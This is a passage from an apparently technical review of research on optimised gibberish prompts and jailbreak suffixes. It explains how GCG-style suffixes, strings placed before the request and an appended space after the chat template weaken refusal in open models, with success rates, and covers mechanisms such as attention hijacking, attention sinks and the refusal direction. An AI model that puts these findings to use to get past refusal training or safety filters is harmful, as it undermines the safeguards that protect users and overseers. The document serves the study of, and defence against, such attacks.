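Successful prompts made the target sentence more probable than a plain request to repeat it did for Llama 2, but less probable for Vicuna. A clear instruction is therefore not always the most effective input for producing a given output. Yet the gibberish was far more brittle than a clear instruction would normally be. Besides the failures after one-token edits, removing the punctuation stopped 97% of the prompts from working. An association with "wiki" should remain when a bracket is removed, so these strings must depend on more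 than their recognisable words.

### "Unnatural languages"

The most ambitious defence of the features view came from a team that included Kolter. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for strings that models could translate back into a given text. For an original text $S$, the search chose the string

$$S' = \arg\max_x \sum_{M} \sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t),$$

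where $M$ runs over two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and $t$ over tasks such as "translate this into natural language". The search began by shuffling the words of $S$ and scattering exclamation marks among them. It then replaced tokens much as GCG does, keeping only changes that suited both models.

The team then asked models ordinary questions about the strings. One set concerned 100 facts about invented companies and people, so no model could answer from memory. The other was 100 easy arithmetic word problems. As a control, the team also gave the models the shuffled text with exclamation marks that the search had started from.

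| Models | Questions | Original text | Shuffled text | Searched string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two used in the search | Invented facts | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Five others | Invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Two used in the search | Arithmetic | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Five others | Arithmetic | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The five other models included GPT-4o, which answered 88% of the questions about invented facts and 53% of the arithmetic problems. The strings therefore kept information that models outside the search could use. The comparison with shuffled text shows how useful the right words are without their order. They are often enough for invented facts, since a question about which company did something is easy to answer if the text names only one company. In the arithmetic problems, the searched strings did twice as well as shuffled text on the five other models, so the search had added something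 useful beyond the words themselves.

Models could solve some of the unreadable problems without chat training. After seeing eight worked examples in ordinary English, the base version of Llama-3-8B solved 42% of the unreadable problems and 87% of the readable ones, while the base version of Mistral-7B solved 38% and 71%.

### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the one with mislabelled pictures of dogs. They started with LIMA, a collection of 1,000 instructions with good answers. The instructions were too long for the search, so they had GPT-4 shorten them. They then replaced each shortened instruction with an unreadable version and left the answers in plain English. They fine-tuned three models on this material and three more on the readable short instructions.

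A judging model compared the two groups' answers, and a 50% win rate would have been a tie. The models tuned on unreadable instructions won 49.78% of comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B, an average of 49.71%. The paper also gives the average as 48.82% in one place. Models tuned on random tokens or on no instruction did much worse.

On a broader set of test questions, Llama-3-70B scored 76.0% after tuning on readable instructions, 74.8% after tuning on unreadable ones, 62.7% with random tokens and 63.1% with empty instructions. The last two scores are high enough to show that a model can learn a lot from the answers alone. The remaining 12 percentage points or so depend on a connection between instruction and answer, and the unreadable strings preserved nearly all of that gain.

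In another test, models trained on arithmetic problems in unreadable form solved 31.8% of new unreadable problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on readable ones. The strings must have something in common that a model can learn, though the models may have learned only to ignore the kind of junk that the search leaves behind.

When Duan and colleagues removed tokens from the strings one at a time, the tokens that came from the original text usually mattered more than the others. The model's internal vectors for a string also moved closer to those for the readable version when a question about the string followed. The team concludes that models filter out noise, pick out keywords and use the context to infer how the words belong together.

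This explanation weakens the title's claim. The search starts with the words of the original text, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the results inevitably contain some of them. When they started the search without the original tokens and barred it from using them, performance was significantly worse. A published string about a company's share price still contains "stock", "price", "week" and "20%". People can read these features, and the experiments mainly show that models are good at interpreting noisy text.

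Another test in the paper is also inconclusive. Duan and colleagues kept only the 70% of tokens that most influenced the model, in their original order, and surrounded them with random tokens. Llama-3-70B then solved 28% of the problems, compared with 75% when given the searched strings. But in the printed example, about starfish with different numbers of arms, the shortened text omits the number 14, which the searched string keeps. Nobody could solve the problem without that number, so part of the gap reflects missing information rather than a hidden feature.

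### Key words, filler and the last token

To find out how such strings are structured, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, broke down 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B into parts. Each prompt had made the model produce exactly the same continuation as a real Wikipedia passage did. They then repeated the main experiments on five other models.

At least one token could be deleted from 73.2% of the prompts without changing the continuation, and on average 2.6 of the ten tokens were removed. Digits, punctuation, code and similar fragments made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but 24.1% of those that remained. Some of the gibberish is probably there only because the search has to fill a fixed number of token positions.

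The last token was the exception, since deleting or replacing it almost always ruined the continuation. It also tended to fit what came next. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occurred in the model's training text, but the last token and the first token of the continuation formed a pair about as common as those in ordinary writing. For example, one prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues."

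To study the remaining tokens, Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens in each position. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average was about 303 substitutes, but the median was only 15, because a minority of tokens could be replaced by almost anything. The team calls these tokens fillers. Others, which it calls keywords, had few substitutes, usually with a related meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Only about 3% of replacements changed just one word of the continuation, as this one did.

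This partly explains the conflict with the placeholder test, in which nearly every token of an evil twin seemed to matter. Hundreds of tokens may work in place of a filler even if the placeholder or an empty position does not. Token order also mattered. When the team shuffled everything except the last token, the overlap with the original continuation averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of that loss may come from breaking up short groups of tokens, including words that span several tokens.

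Many of these findings also hold for ordinary language. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, and the last token was again crucial. What remained often looked like a telegram or a list. Models may also use only part of a normal sentence, so it is misleading to assume that they process gibberish strangely but sentences as people do. A search that scores strings only by the model's output is not pushed to include the rest of the sentence.

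After seeing the continuation, the four researchers could also tell which tokens were likely to matter. The tokens they marked as important had a median of two substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes similar experiments in image recognition, in which people guessed a computer's label for most adversarial images well above chance when they could choose from a list. In both cases, people had a hint about the output, which made the task easier than interpreting the input unaided.

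### Rare words and unusual activations

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, extended the analysis to 17 open models and a small model they trained on children's stories. The small model's vocabulary consisted of whole words, so its prompts could not contain syllables or scraps of code, but the search still produced gibberish. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", it returned a string of 19 words that began with "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ended with "dancers" and a full stop. Word fragments are therefore not the main reason that optimised strings are unreadable.

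One token in each prompt usually had far more influence than the rest. In the example about Tom, deleting the full stop changed the model's output by 16.2 on the scale used for the evil twins, while deleting the next most important token changed it by 2.8. Punctuation was the most common type among these dominant tokens, at least in models without chat training, and nouns were the largest group overall. The same was true of ordinary prompts. This helps explain why LM Babel fails so often without its punctuation.

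For the two models whose training text Melamed and colleagues could examine, the optimised prompts used more tokens that were rare in that text than ordinary prompts did. They suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained and so give a stronger signal during the search. If so, part of the gibberish comes from accidents of training rather than from what the tokens mean.

The models' internal vectors also differed between optimised and ordinary prompts. In each layer, a simple classifier could tell the two apart with high accuracy using only a few entries of the vector at the last token. But setting those entries to zero affected the output about equally for both kinds of prompt in most layers, so optimised prompts do not seem to depend on these entries any more than ordinary prompts do.

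### Suffixes that carry a harmless style

The studies so far concern standalone prompts. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the features view to suffixes and refusal. They used harmless questions and answers to optimise suffixes that would make a model reply in a particular style to any question. They then tested whether the same suffixes affected refusal, although the optimisation data contained no forbidden requests.

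Some of the suffixes weakened refusal considerably and others had little effect, depending on the style and the model. Conversely, some suffixes optimised on harmful material gave answers to harmless questions a recognisable style, such as constant repetition or a resemblance to computer programming. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a jailbreak suffix may contain a feature strong enough to dominate the model's behaviour.

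This is the best evidence here that a suffix can affect refusal through something people would find meaningful, at least in the output. But the team reports that it couldn't identify a style for every suffix, and some of the clearest cases were soft prompts, whose vectors are not limited to real tokens. A style may also weaken refusal simply because refusals tend to open with the same few words, and anything that pushes the reply towards a different opening makes those words less likely.

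### Transfer as a test of the two views

A prompt that relies on features learned from text should also work on other models trained on similar text, while one that relies on accidents of a single model's weights should not. The imitation prompts do well on this test, since evil twins from Vicuna worked on Gemini Pro and Duan's strings worked on GPT-4o. The prompts that transfer best may also be the easiest to explain. Rakotonirina and colleagues found in earlier work that the machine-made prompts that transferred best contained more English words and depended less on word order than those that did not transfer.

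Jailbreak suffixes transfer between models much less consistently. In 2023 they usually worked on GPT-3.5 but hardly ever on Claude 2, even when the attacker had several to try. In the 2026 tests of prompt injection, strings optimised on one Qwen3 model sometimes worked on larger models in the same family but almost never on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that many of these strings depend on something specific to a model family.

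Transfer is an imperfect test, though, whether it succeeds or fails. Successful transfer does not prove that two models share a meaningful feature, because they may also share accidental properties, such as the overlaps between features that let attacks transfer in the small networks Stevinson's team studied.

Failure is also ambiguous when the request is forbidden, because stronger safety training or a filter could have caused it. Evil twins avoid this problem because they involve no request that a model should refuse. Claude 3 Haiku still answered only 36% of them faithfully, which shows that models can differ in how they handle an unreadable string even when refusal isn't a factor.

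### From imitations to jailbreak suffixes

People can recover the most meaning from strings that a search built to reproduce a particular text. An evil twin has to make a set of detailed replies probable, and one of Duan's strings has to preserve the names and numbers needed to answer a later question. Both are hard to do without keeping some relevant words. LM Babel strings usually give a person only a hint of the topic or source.

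A jailbreak suffix follows a request that already states the subject in plain words, so it only has to make the model more likely to begin with "Sure" than with a refusal. It might use an instruction, as in the fragments that Zou's team found in 2023, or a style, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. But it could also succeed without any content comparable to "aerate soil". The success of keyword analysis on imitation prompts is therefore a poor guide to how much meaning a typical suffix contains.

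Prompts optimised for chat models may also contain less filler. In the deletion experiments, Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 60% of the prompts for OLMo-7B but only 27% of those for its chat-trained version, from which they removed an average of 0.4 tokens. This is weak evidence, since each model had only about a hundred prompts, but it is consistent with the fragility of GCG suffixes under small edits.

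Most suffixes do not work on many requests, which suggests that not every suffix amounts to a general instruction to comply. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examined more than 1,000 suffixes for Gemma 2, each optimised on a single request. Most worked on at least a little over 2% of the harmful requests in the test, but the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. These are the most likely to contain something general, though it cannot be identified from their tokens.

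## 2024–2026: What a suffix does inside the model

When researchers can't tell from a suffix's tokens why it works, they can examine the vectors that the model computes from those tokens. They first need something to measure, such as an internal signal that rises when the model is about to refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) described such a signal, and several later studies of suffixes rely on it.

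### The refusal direction

The team studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the chat template tokens. For layer $l$ and template position $i$, they averaged the vectors for the harmful instructions to get $\mu_i^{(l)}$, averaged those for the harmless instructions to get $\nu_i^{(l)}$, and subtracted:

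$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

If the vectors had only two entries and the averages were $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the difference would be $(2, 0)$, so the two groups would differ only along the first axis. Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual prompts, such as their topics, if the two sets don't differ in some other systematic way.

This gives one vector for each combination of layer and template position. Arditi and colleagues tested them all on separate prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least. They call it the refusal direction.

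A direction can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without influencing the reply, so the team also changed the vectors while the models were running. When they added the refusal direction, the models refused harmless instructions. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous because some poses strain the body. When the team erased the direction by subtracting the part of every vector that lay along it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Their scores on most tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Llama-3-70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test with the direction removed and 79.9% with it intact.

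The refusal direction is named for what it does when someone manipulates it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm", "danger" or something people have no word for.

### One suffix in Qwen 1.8B

The team then used the refusal direction to study an adversarial suffix in the smallest of the 13 models, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same number of tokens. For each run, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the residual stream at the last template token, from which the model computes the first token of its reply.

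The similarity was very high for the plain requests and stayed high with random strings, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. Being unreadable was therefore not enough to weaken the refusal signal in this model, which is consistent with how easily small random edits break suffixes.

To find where the signal was lost, Arditi and colleagues picked out the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. With the suffix in place, these heads contributed much less, and most of their attention shifted from the request to the suffix. Random strings did not cause a comparable shift. The team described the suffix as "hijacking" the heads' attention, and later papers have kept the term.

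The case study covers one suffix in one model, and the team says it is not a comprehensive explanation. The study shows that attention shifts and the refusal signal falls at the same time, but it does not separate the effects of these two changes.

### Two ways for a head's contribution to fall

Because an attention head computes a weighted sum, its contribution to refusal is easy to split up by token. Let $\hat r$ be the refusal direction scaled to length 1, $x_j$ the vector that enters the layer at position $j$, and $W$ the table by which the head transforms it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the head's contribution at template position $i$ is

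$$c_i = \hat r \cdot \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad s_j = \hat r \cdot W x_j.$$

Each earlier position therefore has a single number $s_j$, its refusal score in that head, and the head averages these scores using its attention weights.

Suppose the tokens of a request have a refusal score of 4 and receive 80% of a head's attention, while the template tokens have a score of 0 and receive the other 20%. The head contributes $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$. A suffix with a score of 0 could dilute the request's signal by taking 60% of the attention, which would leave 20% for the request and lower the contribution to 0.8. A suffix with a score of $-8$ could produce the same result with only 20% of the attention. The request would keep 60%, but the suffix would cancel part of its signal, giving $2.4 - 1.6 = 0.8$.

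If a suffix does act as a combination of vectors, it therefore only has to lower this one number in enough heads. The suffix comes after the request and information flows only forward, so the vectors at the request's own tokens are the same with or without it. If the model has computed at those positions that the request is harmful, that result is still there when the attack succeeds, and the suffix can only change how much of it reaches the template and the reply.

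This also helps explain why the answers are fluent and relevant. Attention heads that play no part in refusal can still get the subject of the request from its tokens, and so can every later position in the reply. GCG's loss is lower for suffixes that keep this information available, because the target opening repeats the request.

### More than one direction

Later studies found more than one relevant direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two of them. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, each containing infinitely many that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025; not the team behind *Unleashing the Unseen*) separated a direction for harmfulness, measured at the user's instruction, from one for refusal, measured at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the harmfulness signal remained.

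Arditi and colleagues had mentioned an earlier sign of this distinction. Another team had found that adversarial suffixes barely changed how models represent harmfulness, whereas activation along the refusal direction fell sharply in Qwen. The two findings are compatible if the harmfulness and refusal directions represent different things.

Their tests also suggest that a model can still refuse requests after one direction is erased. With the direction erased, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a standard set of requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with Meta's default system prompt. Qwen 7B showed no such gap. The researchers could not explain the difference by the wording of the prompts alone.

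A drop in activation along one direction is therefore good evidence that a suffix weakened refusal, but the suffix may have had other effects too.

### 1,200 suffixes in Gemma 2

Studying a single suffix also can't explain why some suffixes work on many requests and others on few. To investigate this, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif ran GCG on Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, and produced 1,200 suffixes for *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They combined each suffix with 741 harmful instructions, which gave them nearly 900,000 prompts.

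They used two standard methods to find which parts of a computation matter. One, attention knockout, blocks the flow of information between two groups of positions. For example, it can prevent the template tokens from attending to the suffix while the rest of the model runs normally. If the attack then fails, it needed that path. Otherwise, some other path must be enough.

Activation patching copies internal vectors from one run into another. For example, a researcher might run the model on a prompt where an attack failed, replacing some of the vectors with those from a prompt where the attack worked. If the model now complies, the copied vectors were sufficient to cause compliance in that setting, whereas knockout tests whether something is necessary.

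Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the path from the suffix to the last template tokens, just before the reply, is critical. They call the mechanism shallow because it depends on those few positions. In principle, a suffix could instead have influenced the reply tokens directly as the model wrote them.

Knockout alone does not show whether a suffix dilutes the refusal signal or cancels it, because refusal could return in either case. In the usual version of the method, the remaining attention weights are rescaled to add up to 1. In the diluting example above, blocking the suffix would leave 50% of the attention on the request and 50% on the template, raising the head's contribution from 0.8 to 2. In the cancelling example, blocking the suffix would raise the contribution to 3.

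### The dominance score

Attention weights alone are a poor measure of influence, because a position can receive a large weight and still add almost nothing if its value vector is very short. Ben-Tov's team therefore measured how much of attention's output comes from the suffix, using what they call a dominance score. At a given template position and layer, let $u$ be the vector that attention adds to the residual stream, and $u_S$ the part of it that comes from the suffix tokens. In simplified form, leaving out rescaling steps and the averaging over positions, such a score is

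$$D_S = \frac{u_S \cdot u}{u \cdot u}.$$

If the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$ and everything else contributes $(1, -1)$, the total is $(4, 0)$. The suffix's dominance is $12/16$, or 0.75, and the rest has 0.25. The second entries cancel, so they don't affect either share. In this form the shares always add to 1, but one of them can be negative if its vector points against the total.

GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other types of suffix in the comparison. More dominant suffixes also tended to be more universal. At layer 20 of Gemma's 26 layers, the correlation between a suffix's dominance and the share of harmful requests on which it worked was 0.55. Dominance therefore accounts for only about 30% of the variation in universality (0.55 squared), and something else must explain much of the rest.

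The correlation could also arise if universal suffixes had some other property that raised their dominance. The most useful evidence against this is the team's defence, which scales down the largest 1% of attention's contributions while the model runs. On three models, it reduced attack success from about 60% to between 9% and 24% and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by at most about 2 points. An attack variant based on the same finding also supports the causal claim.

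A minority of attacks still worked against the defence, and these might have used smaller contributions or another path. An attacker who knew about the defence could perhaps find suffixes that spread their influence more evenly. JBShield failed against attacks designed for it, which is a reason to wait until this defence has been tested in the same way.

High dominance helps explain why a few unreadable tokens can outweigh a clearly harmful request, but it explains less about why those particular tokens have that effect. Readable text could also have a high score, since the formula doesn't take words or grammar into account.

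### Attention sinks

The high dominance may come from how models ordinarily use attention. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of attention from later positions whether or not their content is relevant. The marker at the start of the text is usually one, and punctuation and chat template tokens can be too.

Sinks are a normal part of a working model. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute must still put its weight somewhere. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that the head can put it on a sink whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In the paper's experiments, a single attention head learned to use a sink in every run when trained on a task that sometimes required it to suppress its output. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* describes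 the sink on the first token as crucial for fluency, and finds that long repetitions of one token disrupt it.

According to *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Weakening these sinks' influence reduced attack success by up to 84%, and strengthening it raised attack success by up to 276%. These changes are relative, so an 84% reduction would bring a success rate of 50% down to 8%, and a 276% increase would bring 10% up to about 38%. Both figures are the largest effects across several models and types of suffix attack, so typical effects were smaller.

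The paper links these sinks to the refusal direction. In each layer, the suffix's sink tokens cause small changes along that direction, which add up over many layers until the residual stream no longer points towards refusal. A suffix would then not need one decisive component. For example, a loss of 0.2 in each of 20 layers would cancel a signal of 4.

This account is in some tension with the usual one, because a sink with a value vector near zero adds almost nothing in any direction. Such a token could still dilute refusal by taking attention away from the request. But to push against refusal directly, or to score highly on dominance, it must have a larger value vector than an ordinary sink. Suffix tokens may attract attention as sinks do but also contribute something that ordinary sinks don't.

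Attention sinks might also explain why suffixes contain so much punctuation. If punctuation marks already attract attention, and attracting attention makes a suffix more effective, the search would tend to select them. This would fit the strong influence of punctuation in the LM Babel prompts and the prompts Melamed's team studied in 2025. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on jailbreak suffixes by comparing equally effective strings with and without punctuation.

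The same token need not become a sink in every model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sinks in that model to an interaction of three components. Other models lack at least one of these components but still have sinks, so they must produce them differently. A suffix that exploits the details of one model's sinks might therefore fail on another, which may be one reason many suffixes transfer poorly.

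### Heads that still respond to harm

Yin, Han and Li (2026) found in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* that a suffix can lower the refusal signal at the last template token without removing it from the whole model. They studied Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using pairs in which the model refused a plain request but answered the version with an attack.

They started from the refusal direction in a middle layer and worked backwards through the tables of earlier heads to calculate which output from each head would strengthen that direction. They compared each head's contribution on harmless requests, refused requests and successful attacks. Some heads, mostly in early layers, responded to plain harmful requests but were strongly suppressed during attacks. Others, in the middle layers, kept responding to harm even when the model complied.

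Suppressing only eight heads of the first kind raised the rate of jailbreak-like replies from 0% to over 95% on requests that the models would normally refuse. Yin and colleagues conclude that this is enough to bypass refusal, though it is not necessarily the only method that real attacks use.

They also traced the suppression to individual tokens and found that tokens from the attack text made negative contributions in the suppressed heads. This resembles the cancelling suffix in the earlier example more than the diluting one. In the middle-layer heads that kept responding, the attack text strengthened the response.

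These results look different from those in Qwen, where the signal at the last token fell almost to the level seen for harmless requests. Part of the difference may be that Arditi's team measured the whole residual stream, while Yin's team measured its sources separately. For example, if two heads contribute 3 and 2 and others contribute $-4$, the total is only 1, even though the first two heads still respond to harm. The models and attacks also differed. Yin's team combined the results for GCG with those for three methods that produce readable prompts, so we can't tell from them whether gibberish and readable attacks suppress the same heads.

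The pairs were also highly selected. About 10,000 attack attempts yielded only 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3 in which the plain request failed and the attack worked. The findings therefore describe successful attacks and might not hold for near misses.

### Where refusal has to weaken

If the refusal signal exists at many layers and positions, a suffix might have to weaken it at all of them or only at one critical point. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) compared suffixes selected to weaken the refusal direction at a single layer and position of Llama-2-7B-Chat with suffixes selected to weaken it throughout the model.

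On new harmful requests, 91% of the replies to the second kind of suffix contained no standard refusal phrase, compared with 84% for the first kind and 76% for an ordinary GCG suffix made with the same limited budget. Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal may be spread across the model, but note that a broader target could simply give the search more information.

The measure is weak, because even without a suffix 39% of replies lacked the listed phrases, and two automatic judges found none of those replies harmful. Neither judge marked more than 9% of the replies to any suffix as harmful, and they disagreed about which of the two kinds of suffix worked better. When the researchers erased the refusal direction inside the model, one judge marked 54% of replies as harmful and the other marked 62%. The suffixes therefore mostly changed how the model declined, or produced replies that did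 not provide the forbidden material.

*Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, an abstract of the same project on the ICLR 2026 site, reports the opposite result, that weakening refusal at one layer and position works better than weakening it everywhere. The question remains open because the project's conclusions contradict each other and there were so few harmful replies.

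### Strings placed before the request

Most of the evidence so far concerns strings placed directly before the chat template. If they work only because of that position, the same kind of search should do badly when the string is placed elsewhere. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested this by running GCG with the string either after or before the request. The experiment used 100 requests from AdvBench and five models of about 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 judging the replies.

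| Model | String before the request | String after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

The suffix did better than the string in front on four of the five models, clearly so on Mistral, but the differences on DeepSeek and Llama 2 are small enough to be chance. On Qwen, the string in front did considerably better. An optimised string therefore does not always need to be next to the template to work, even if suffixes depend on their path to it.

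Eddoubi and colleagues also measured how much attention the tokens of the reply gave to the optimised string and to the request. With successful suffixes on Llama 2, the string received more attention in the later layers, as the hijacking account predicts. When successful strings were placed before the request, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request, and earlier layers gave the string more attention than later ones. They found the same pattern in the other models and warn against treating attention as a complete measure of influence.

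The strings placed before the request may still have had substantial influence, because they can change the vectors at the request's own tokens, which come after them. Later positions that collect information from the request then also collect the string's effect on it. A suffix can't act this way because it comes after the request. The attention figures can't separate the string's influence from the request's own content once the two have mixed, so a knockout experiment on these strings would be more informative.

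Eddoubi and colleagues also averaged attention weights from the reply tokens, whereas Ben-Tov's team measured contributions to the template tokens in Gemma 2. A string in front could still have high dominance at the template while receiving little attention from the reply.

### One mechanism or several

The findings on suffixes suggest a fairly coherent sequence. Suffix tokens attract attention, sometimes by acting as attention sinks. Their contributions then dominate what attention adds at the template tokens, and the refusal signal weakens, which makes a compliant opening more probable. Each step has some experimental support, but from different models, and no study has followed a large set of suffixes through the whole sequence.

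Dilution and cancellation probably both occur, and a single suffix could do both. The shift of attention in Qwen suggests that the request's signal loses weight, and the token measurements in the two Llama models suggest that attack tokens also counteract it. GCG selects suffixes only by their result, so the mixture may differ between suffixes, and between the heads that one suffix affects.

The strings placed in front of the request show that a search can also reach the same result in a different way, and attention may not be essential. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention and instead carries information forward in a running summary of the text, and found that it still has a refusal direction. In a test with 200 prompts, removing this direction raised the success rate of harmful requests from 10.5% to 41.5%. An attack called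 prefix injection succeeded 98% of the time on this model, and strengthening the refusal direction at a suitable point reduced that to 5%.

This shows that an attack on such a model can get past refusal without redirecting attention, and that restoring the refusal signal can still stop it. It doesn't show how gibberish would affect the model, because prefix injection is not a GCG suffix. Weakened refusal may be common to most of these attacks, and hijacked attention may be the usual way a suffix causes it in a transformer.

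Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, because the experiments need access to a model's internal vectors and many successful attacks. Arditi's team found refusal directions in models with up to 72 billion weights, but studied the suffix in one with 1.8 billion. The main results on dominance come from a model with about 2 billion weights, and the head-level results from models with 7 and 8 billion. In a separate test on Google's Gemma 3 family, run on a limited computing budget, Cakar and colleagues found that 58% of replies from the 1-billion-weight model contained no refusal phrases, compared with 34% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. Yin and colleagues tried to extend their analysis to Llama-3-70B, but so few attacks succeeded that they treat the result as supplementary.

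## 2023–2026: What the strings show about alignment training

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a working suffix shows that this training has a gap. Researchers disagree about whether the gap comes from the choice of training examples, from how little of each reply the training changes, or from faults in the underlying model unrelated to the assistant's character. One theoretical result suggests that training of this kind will always leave some gaps.

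### Harmful and harmless targets

The examples used to train refusal are mostly ordinary language, so the simplest explanation is that refusal does not carry over to strings of brackets and syllables. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) lists two main ways in which safety training fails. One is this problem, known as mismatched generalisation, in which a model can respond to inputs that its refusal training did not cover. The other is competing objectives, in which training a model to be helpful works against training it to refuse.

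*Talking Nonsense* offers a test of mismatched generalisation, because some of the target sentences for its gibberish prompts were harmful ones from AdvBench. These were the easiest sentences to obtain on all four models, though they should have been harder to obtain if refusal training worked on gibberish.

| Model | Harmful sentences | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Corporate emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
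| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 77% | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B | 55% | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama-2-13B | 42% | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that the models lack alignment for prompts unlike their training data. But the AdvBench sentences also had low average perplexity, which makes a target easier to produce whatever its content. These figures alone therefore cannot show that refusal training had no effect.

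Another of their measurements partly avoids this problem. They compared how probable the same sentences were after the gibberish and after a plain request to repeat them. After the plain request, Llama-2-7B gave a typical token of a harmful sentence a probability of about 8%, compared with 10% to 15% for the three harmless collections. After the gibberish, it gave about 62% for harmful sentences and 36% to 55% for the others. Harmful sentences also went from least to most probable in Llama-2-13B. Refusal training therefore had no visible effect on the gibberish, although it did on plain requests.

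The result does not directly apply to jailbreak suffixes, which follow a readable request. These prompts had no readable request, so the model had little to refuse until it began writing the harmful sentence.

### The appended space

A much smaller change can also weaken refusal. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe how an error in another experiment added a single space after the chat template of Vicuna-7B, and the model began answering harmful requests. They then tested 14 open models on 100 requests from AdvBench. The table gives the share of replies without a standard refusal phrase for nine of these models.

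| Model | Normal template | Template plus a space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The space comes after the marker that opens the assistant's reply, where users of an ordinary chat window cannot type. Lin and colleagues present it as a way to probe models, not as a practical attack. Counting refusal phrases can also overstate success. The method correctly classified 74 of the 80 replies that Lin and colleagues checked by hand, but other characters were more likely than the space to produce harmless gibberish. The space did not increase compliance in Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-3.5 Turbo, although some other single characters did.

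Their explanation starts with the tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding usually merges a space with the word after it, so a space rarely appears as a token of its own. Lin and colleagues split 10,000 web texts with six tokenizers, and with five of them, a number followed a lone space at least 96% of the time. A model trained on such text might continue a lone space with "1." and begin a list, which leads away from a refusal.

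The replies partly fit this explanation. Under the normal template, no model began its replies with a number. With the space added, 98% of Guanaco's replies began with one, as did 97% of Mistral's and 82% of Vicuna's. But ChatGLM's replies mostly began with letters and Falcon's with punctuation, so numbered lists cannot explain every model's replies.

Llama 2 normally begins its replies with a space, and the researchers suspected that it had learned this in fine-tuning and that the habit protected it against an appended space. To test this, they fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on 1,000 ordinary instructions, with or without a space at the start of each answer. Appending a space then succeeded 23% of the time on the model trained with spaces and 99% of the time on the model trained without them. Training examples that were not about safety were enough to restore most of the refusals, which supports the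 view that the original training had not covered this format. Appending other punctuation still worked on the model trained with spaces.

### Adversarial training

Developers can try to fill such gaps with adversarial training, in which a program generates attacks on a model during training and the model learns to refuse them. Training cannot include every string, so the method depends on how well the model learns to refuse strings that were not in its training.

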